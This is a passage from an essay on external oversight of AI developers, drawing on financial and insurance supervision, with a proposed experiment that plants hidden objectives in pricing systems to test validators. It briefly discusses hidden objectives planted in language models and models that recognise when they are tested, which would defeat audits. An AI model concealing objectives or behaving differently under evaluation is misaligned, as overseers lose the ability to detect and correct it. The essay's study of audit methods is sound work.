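OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the board committee. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

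In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Legislation could give evaluators authority that companies cannot revoke, and Amodei's outline would let the government block risky training. But evaluators can be useful without such power. The consultants who warned IAG about its discounts had none, and IAG later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars.

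### Financial supervisors' rules for AI

Financial supervisors oversee the banks and insurers that use AI but have no direct authority over most of the companies that develop it. US banking agencies left generative AI out of SR 26-2, but other supervisors have been more willing to cover it.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 for American states to issue. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, and seek audit rights from suppliers. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion in August 2025 on how existing insurance law applies to AI, covering fairness, record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for financial firms'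 use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate the risk of each and test systems before using them.

An insurer that buys a language model to deal with customers can use many of these validation practices. It can compare paired answers and monitor conversations, but it probably can't inspect the training data. Audit rights would help if the developer agreed to them. One small insurer has little bargaining power, but if most large banks and insurers demanded audit rights, developers would have a commercial reason to grant them. OpenAI already supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

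### Would second-line review become paperwork?

Requiring AI companies to certify their compliance could well produce paperwork without real checks. Most of the British insurers whose first declarations the FCA checked had supplied inadequate records, and Massachusetts alleges that the lender Earnest ignored its own policy on compliance certificates. Schuett expects similar temptations at AI companies, because pausing development is extremely costly and staff could comply with a safety framework only superficially. The paperwork could also take up the time of the few people who understand both auditing and AI, who could otherwise be investigating models.

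Poor records also make it expensive to check past decisions, as Australian insurers found when they tried to review their old premiums. A form asking whether customers could see the effect of IAG's cupping rule might have been worthwhile, especially since some staff already had concerns and needed someone senior to hear them.

On balance, the objection that reviews are mere paperwork is stronger against those that end in a document than against those that end in a test the system can fail. Developers could help outsiders tell which kind of review they conduct by publishing, each year, how many training runs and releases their reviewers delayed or changed. If a company reported none for several years, it would be hard to argue that its reviews were more than paperwork.

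### An experiment with planted objectives

Planting hidden objectives in pricing models, as AI researchers have done in language models, would show how well validators detect them and how much validators depend on being able to read the objective.

The organisers would simulate an insurer so that they knew every customer's true cost. They would then build six versions of its pricing system, each with documentation stating that customers of equal risk pay equal margins.

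| Version | Why long-standing customers pay more | A test that should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal rule | A rule outside the models adds 2% at each renewal | Margin against tenure |
| Cancelled discount | The optimiser raises the starting price to offset the loyalty discount | Pricing a customer with and without the discount |
| Proxy | The demand model uses automatic renewal instead of tenure | Giving everyone the same demand curve |
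| Learned aim | An agent trained by trial and error has learned that they accept increases | Margin against tenure, then comparing checkpoints |
| Harmless, equal prices | They do not | Margin against tenure |
| Harmless, unequal prices | They cost more to insure | Comparing forecast claims with actual claims |

Teams of working validators would review all six in random order, without knowing how many were harmless. Half the teams would receive the usual model documentation, and the other half would also get the insurer's promises to customers. A team would succeed if it identified both the overcharge and its cause. The organisers would also record whether each team refused to approve the system.

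If the promises raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, the experiment would need about 40 reviews of planted versions in each half to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Ten teams in each half would provide that many, but reviews by the same team are not fully independent, so a few more teams would be wise.

The harmless versions matter because without them a validator could score perfectly by flagging everything. Suppose 10 of an industry's 100 pricing systems have a hidden objective, and validators catch 80% of those but also flag 20% of the harmless systems. They would raise 26 warnings, of which only eight would be right. A pricing director could then dismiss most of the warnings with some justification.

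The version with the learned aim is the most useful for judging what carries over to AI. If validators found the learned aim about as often as the renewal rule, they would probably be relying on tests of the final prices, which an auditor can partly replicate on a language model. If they found the rule in 70% of reviews and the learned aim in 30%, much of their skill would be in reading code and documents, which would transfer poorly to AI. Even a good result would not apply to models that can recognise when they are being tested, because none of these pricing systems could do that.

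Validators who know they are in an experiment will also search harder than usual. An insurer could get a more realistic figure by putting altered copies into its ordinary review queue and telling only the head of internal audit. No copy would ever set a real price. The insurer could then follow each warning through the company to see whether anybody cancelled the launch.
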